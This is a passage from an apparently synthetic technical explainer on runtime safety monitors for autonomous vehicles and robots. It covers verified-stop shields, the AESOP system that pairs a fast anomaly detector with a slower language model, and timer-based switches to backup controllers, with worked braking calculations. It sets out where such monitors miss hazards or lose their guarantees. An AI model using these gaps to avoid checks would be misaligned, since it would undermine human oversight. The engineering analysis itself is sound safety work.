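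The bursts could also be longer. A link that fails for one second every 17 minutes also loses one verdict in a thousand, and the vehicle would stop at every failure even with a limit of 20. The average miss rate is therefore not enough to choose a timeout. The engineer has to measure how long the bursts last, on the roads and at the times of day when the vehicle will drive.

A milder first response makes the choice easier. If the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² from the third miss and fully from the twentieth, it needs 24.8 m of free road instead of 26.6 m. With the bursts assumed above, the mild braking lasts 40 ms on average and lowers the speed by less than 0.1 m/s, so passengers would hardly notice most of it.

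### Holding a verified stop

Under the permission rule, the vehicle brakes when permission expires, but the monitor may never have checked whether braking from that position is safe. The monitor can instead approve each stretch of motion together with a stop that begins at its end. Then, if the next approval does not come, the vehicle makes a stop that the monitor has already checked.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend a shield of this kind from robot arms to other robots. The learned controller chooses an action that lasts several time steps, and the shield runs at every step:

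1. It takes the next single step of the intended motion and appends a complete stop.
2. It computes all the space that the robot could occupy during the step and the stop, and all the space that people and other obstacles could reach in the same time. Both calculations allow for measurement errors, disturbances and delays.
3. If the two never overlap, the robot executes the step and keeps the new stop in reserve. If they overlap, it executes the stop from the last successful check.

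The proof works by induction. The robot starts at rest, and each step it executes ends where a verified stop begins, so it always has a verified stop available. This holds even if the check crashes or takes too long, provided the motor controller stores the verified stop and can start it without the shield.

The shield is less restrictive if it checks more often than the learned controller acts. Suppose the example vehicle's learned controller chose an action every 500 ms. A shield that ran once per action would have to approve 7.5 m of driving followed by 18.75 m of braking, or 26.25 m in total. A shield that ran every 20 ms would have to approve only 0.3 m of driving before the same braking distance, or 19.05 m in total.

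A slow monitor can use the same method if the controller commits to its commands in advance. For example, the vehicle could drive in stretches of 120 ms. While it executes one stretch, the monitor checks the next one and the stop that follows it. The vehicle needs 3.6 m for the two stretches at constant speed and 18.75 m for braking, a total of 22.35 m. If a verdict takes 300 ms, the vehicle starts its verified stop at the end of the current stretch. A late verdict then delays the vehicle without making it unsafe, as long as the check allowed for everything that could happen during the stop.

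A shield that checks frequently, but only one step ahead before the stop, may approve the start of an action and then have to interrupt it with hard braking a moment later. Thumm and colleagues therefore add a second check before each action begins, which covers the whole action and a stop at its end. If that check fails, the robot searches for a better action. One method tries random actions until one passes. The other searches the straight line to the intended position for the farthest point the robot can reach without a possible collision. If neither method finds a suitable action, the robot uses a neutral one, such as not moving, and the shield continues to protect it.

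In a simulation of a robot arm working next to a person, the shield alone stopped the arm in 2.5% of the learned controller's steps. Adding either method cut this to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce the arm's performance, and the straight-line method reduced it slightly. In simpler navigation tasks, the straight-line method worked better because random sampling often failed to find a safe action.

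Thumm and colleagues also tried to teach the controller to avoid interventions by penalising each one during training. In one of the navigation tasks, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the controller avoid interventions but perform worse at the task.

### A fast detector and a slow language model

A shield like this can only handle obstacles it can describe by position and speed. It can't tell that a landing pad is on fire, or that a stop sign is only a picture on a billboard. Large language models can often interpret such scenes but may take seconds to do so. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that combines a large language model with a fast detector and a planner that gives the language model time to answer.

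The fast detector checks whether the robot has seen anything similar before. Beforehand, an embedding model turns descriptions of normal scenes into lists of numbers, or vectors, such that scenes with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. During operation, the detector computes the vector *e* of the current scene and compares it with every stored vector *e*<sub>*i*</sub>. The simplest anomaly score is

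score = −max over *i* of (*e*<sub>*i*</sub> · *e*) / (|*e*<sub>*i*</sub>| × |*e*|).

The fraction is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, so the score rises as the scene becomes less familiar. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, for example the value that 95% of the normal scenes score below.

The planner uses model predictive control, which plans several seconds ahead at every step but executes only the first command. It computes one trajectory to the goal and one to each of several recovery regions, such as an alternative landing site. Each recovery trajectory must reach its region within *T* steps. Two further conditions link the trajectories:

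- The first command towards the goal is also the first command of every recovery trajectory.
- All recovery trajectories share their first *K* commands, where *K* is the longest time that the language model may take, counted in steps.

The first condition ensures that no single command towards the goal can put the recovery regions out of reach. The second lets the robot start a recovery before the required region is known.

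The system then works as follows:

1. In normal operation, the robot executes the first command towards the goal at each step, and the detector scores each scene.
2. When the detector raises an alarm, the system sends a description of the scene to the language model and fixes the list of recovery regions from which the model can choose.
3. While the model works, the planner keeps all of these regions reachable. After *k* steps, the recovery trajectories have to share only the next *K* − *k* commands and must reach their regions within *T* − *k* steps. The robot can still make progress towards the goal, but it usually slows down.
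4. The model answers with 0 if the anomaly is harmless, and the robot resumes normal operation. Otherwise it answers with the number of a recovery region, and the robot goes there.

Suppose the example vehicle's detector flags an unfamiliar object on the road, and the language model has to determine whether it is a rock or an empty bag. When the answer arrives, the vehicle must still be able to stop before reaching the object. The table gives the weakest constant braking that makes this possible and the vehicle's speed at the end of the wait.

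| Distance to the object | Answer within 1.5 s | Answer within 4.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Brakes at 0.3 m/s², to 14.6 m/s | Brakes at 2.7 m/s², to 3.2 m/s |
| 30 m | Brakes at 2.6 m/s², to 11.2 m/s | Brakes at 3.75 m/s² and stops |
| 20 m | Brakes at 5.5 m/s², to 6.7 m/s | Brakes at 5.6 m/s² and stops |

If the detector detects the object at 40 m, waiting up to 1.5 seconds for an answer has almost no drawback. At 30 m, using a model that takes 4.3 seconds is no better than stopping immediately, except that the system then has a verdict on whether the vehicle can drive on.

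### What AESOP guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a solution at the start, the robot will always stay within its limits and have at least one recovery region within reach. If the language model chooses a region, the robot reaches it within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm and can remain there.

The proof assumes that the robot can stay in each recovery region indefinitely, as a drone can after it has landed, that the planner's model of the robot's motion is exact, and that the language model answers within *K* steps. The theorem does not guarantee that the detector will notice a hazard or that the language model will choose a suitable region. In normal operation it guarantees only one reachable region, so the language model could have no choice, although the planner always kept at least two reachable in the simulations.

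Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. They allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer and compared three planners.

| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen region |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer arrives | 15% |
| Keeps recovery regions reachable but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The planner in the middle row failed because it kept steering the drone towards the goal while the language model was working. By the time the answer arrived, the drone could often no longer reach the region the language model had chosen. The 100% result was largely expected because the simulated answers met the assumed time limit, but it does show that the planner tolerated some error in its model of the drone, which was a simplified version of the simulated physics.

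In the next experiment, a real drone had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the red box, it landed on a blue box instead, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. A keyboard on the ground also triggered the detector. The drone slowed down, then sped up again and headed for the red box after the language model classified the keyboard as harmless.

The paper's headline speed for the detector is 20 checks a second. On the drone's computer, recognising objects took 25 ms and computing the vector took 28 ms, which works out to 18.8 checks a second. The planner took another 23 ms on average, and the whole loop ran at about 10 cycles a second.

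The time limit for the language model was the weakest part of the hardware test. The drone queried GPT-3.5 Turbo over the internet, and answers took 3.1 seconds on average in 500 trial queries. Sinha and colleagues set the limit, *K*, to 4.3 seconds, which 95% of those answers met. No answer was late during the flights, but with the same delays as in the trial, about one in twenty would be, and the proof does not cover late answers. GPT-4 gave better answers in their text-based tests but took almost 19 seconds on average.

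Sinha and colleagues leave the response to a timeout to future work. With their planner, every recovery region on the list is still reachable at step *K*, so the designer could choose a default region in advance, such as the holding zone, and send the drone there if no answer has arrived by then. This would apply the permission rule to the language model, and the guarantee would then hold for any delay, as long as the default region is safe whatever the anomaly is.

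### When the fast detector misses the hazard

AESOP gives the language model time to answer only if the detector raises an alarm. Sinha and colleagues tested detectors on CARLA images with anomalies such as a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. They measured only detection and did not let AESOP control the car.

| Detector | Anomalies found | False alarms on normal scenes |
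|---|---|---|
| MPNet, the small text model used on the drone | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral, a text model about 64 times as large | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP, which works directly on images | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, on routes missing from its stored scenes | 99% | 57% |

The small model that ran at nearly 20 checks a second missed almost a third of the anomalies. Mistral found far more, but on the drone's computer it took 0.32 seconds per scene, or about three checks a second. Sinha and colleagues also corrected the list of objects by hand, so the results for the two text models reflect perfect object recognition. With the uncorrected list, Mistral's average accuracy was at best 70%. Sinha and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator's artificial images, which the object recogniser had not been trained on.

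At 18.8 checks a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce almost one false alarm a second if the errors were independent, though in practice they would cluster. A false alarm only slows the robot down, but if each verdict takes three seconds, frequent alarms could keep it waiting most of the time.

The language model can also be wrong. In tests with written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-3.5 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning recognised 82% of the dangerous anomalies and treated 28% of the harmless ones as dangerous. For GPT-4, the figures were 89% and 10%.

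### How fast such monitors are in 2026

The language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so their response times are weak evidence of how fast current models respond. But systems are still divided into a fast and a slow part. In their survey of April 2026, Li and colleagues estimate that monitors that use large vision-language models to inspect a robot's behaviour give roughly one verdict a second, while geometric filters that correct individual commands run roughly 100 times a second. These figures are orders of magnitude, not measurements on one computer.

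At one verdict a second, the example vehicle travels 15 m between verdicts. If the monitor takes one measurement at a time, the newest verdict can be almost two seconds old. The monitor is then too slow to approve individual commands but fast enough for the language model's role in AESOP, as the 1.5-second column of the braking table shows.

Some recent monitors fall between these speeds. Li and colleagues describe one that learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the relevant objects normally move. It flags unusual motion in under 100 ms, after which the robot can return to an earlier state or make a new plan. The faster version of the filter by Tabbara and colleagues takes about 43 ms. Both are fast because they do a narrower task than a large model that explains what has gone wrong.

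### Switching when the controller is late

A timer can also guard against a late controller. In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) study a switch that hands control to a simple rule-based controller when the learned one is late. They trained a neural network to drive on a simulated highway without delay, then added a delay between each observation and the resulting action while the traffic kept moving.

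The network's probability of leaving the lane rose from one in 10,000 with a fixed delay of 0.1 seconds to 23% at 0.2 seconds and 54% at 0.3 seconds.

The switch starts a timer in each cycle and hands over to a rule-based controller if the timer reaches a limit of either 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The two limits and two rule-based controllers give four possible settings. No single setting was best on every measure, so Su and colleagues looked for a good mixture of the four using a model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of a model's possible behaviours. They optimised the mixture for random delays averaging 0.2 seconds, then also tested it at other delays.

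The table compares the network alone with the optimised switch. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit another vehicle if both kept their present motion, and the table shows the value it fell below 10% of the time. Headway is the time gap to the vehicle in front, and the table shows the median.

| Average delay | Time to collision, alone / with switch | Headway, alone / with switch | Lane departure, alone / with switch |
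|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 17.6 s / 17.3 s | 3.8 s / 4.3 s | 0.6% / 4.1% |
| 0.2 s | 14.5 s / 23.7 s | 4.0 s / 5.9 s | 11.5% / 17.2% |
| 0.3 s | 12.7 s / 37.7 s | 4.3 s / 7.8 s | 28.5% / 35.7% |

At an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the switch kept the car further from other vehicles but made it leave its lane more often. Su and colleagues attribute the lane departures to their rule-based controllers, which consider only headway and time to collision. At an average delay of 0.1 seconds, the switch increased lane departures more than sixfold and slightly worsened the time to collision, so the network would have done better alone on both measures.

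The backup controller also drove much of the time. Delays in the model roughly follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds, so 61% exceed 0.1 seconds and 37% exceed 0.2 seconds. Much of the gain in distance therefore probably comes from the backup controller's more cautious driving rather than from handing over at the right moments.

In the model, the rule-based controller also waits for the late observation before it acts, so the timer changes which controller responds but not how old the observation is. A backup controller with its own fast sensor could act as soon as the timer ran out, and might give different results.

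Su and colleagues tested one network in one simulator, and the network had been trained without delays. They note that a controller could reduce the effect of delay by itself if it adapted to elapsed time.

### When there is no safe stop

Every default that ends in a stop assumes that the machine is safe once it has stopped. This assumption fails in one of Thumm and colleagues' navigation tasks, where a robot has to touch the correct one of several buttons. A button can change from correct to incorrect at the moment of contact, so a robot that stands still may already be breaking the rule against touching incorrect buttons. Thumm and colleagues left this rule out of the shield, which prevented all collisions but not incorrect button presses.

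A walking robot can't freeze in the middle of a step. Its safe state might be standing on both feet, so each approved stretch of motion has to end there. If a step takes 0.4 seconds, the monitor has to approve at least 0.4 seconds of movement at a time. Once the step starts, the robot has to finish it even if the monitor objects, unless it has another stable way to end the step.

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its recovery has to be a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as circling at a safe height. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts. A hovering drone is likewise limited by its battery, but AESOP's proof assumes the drone can stay in the holding zone forever.

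A car that stops on a fast road may still be unsafe, because the vehicles behind it may not be able to stop in time. At 30 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 75 m. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer but takes longer, perhaps 10 seconds, and the monitor would have to approve the whole manoeuvre in advance. If another car may accelerate or brake at 2.5 m/s², its position is uncertain by up to 31 m in either direction after 5 seconds and 125 m after 10. A shield that allowed for this uncertainty would approve the manoeuvre only on a nearly empty road.

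The designer then has to assume that other drivers will behave reasonably, for example by braking for a car that is signalling and slowing down. This assumption weakens the guarantee. The backup controller also has to steer the car to the shoulder, so it needs reliable information about the lanes and surrounding traffic while the main monitor is silent.
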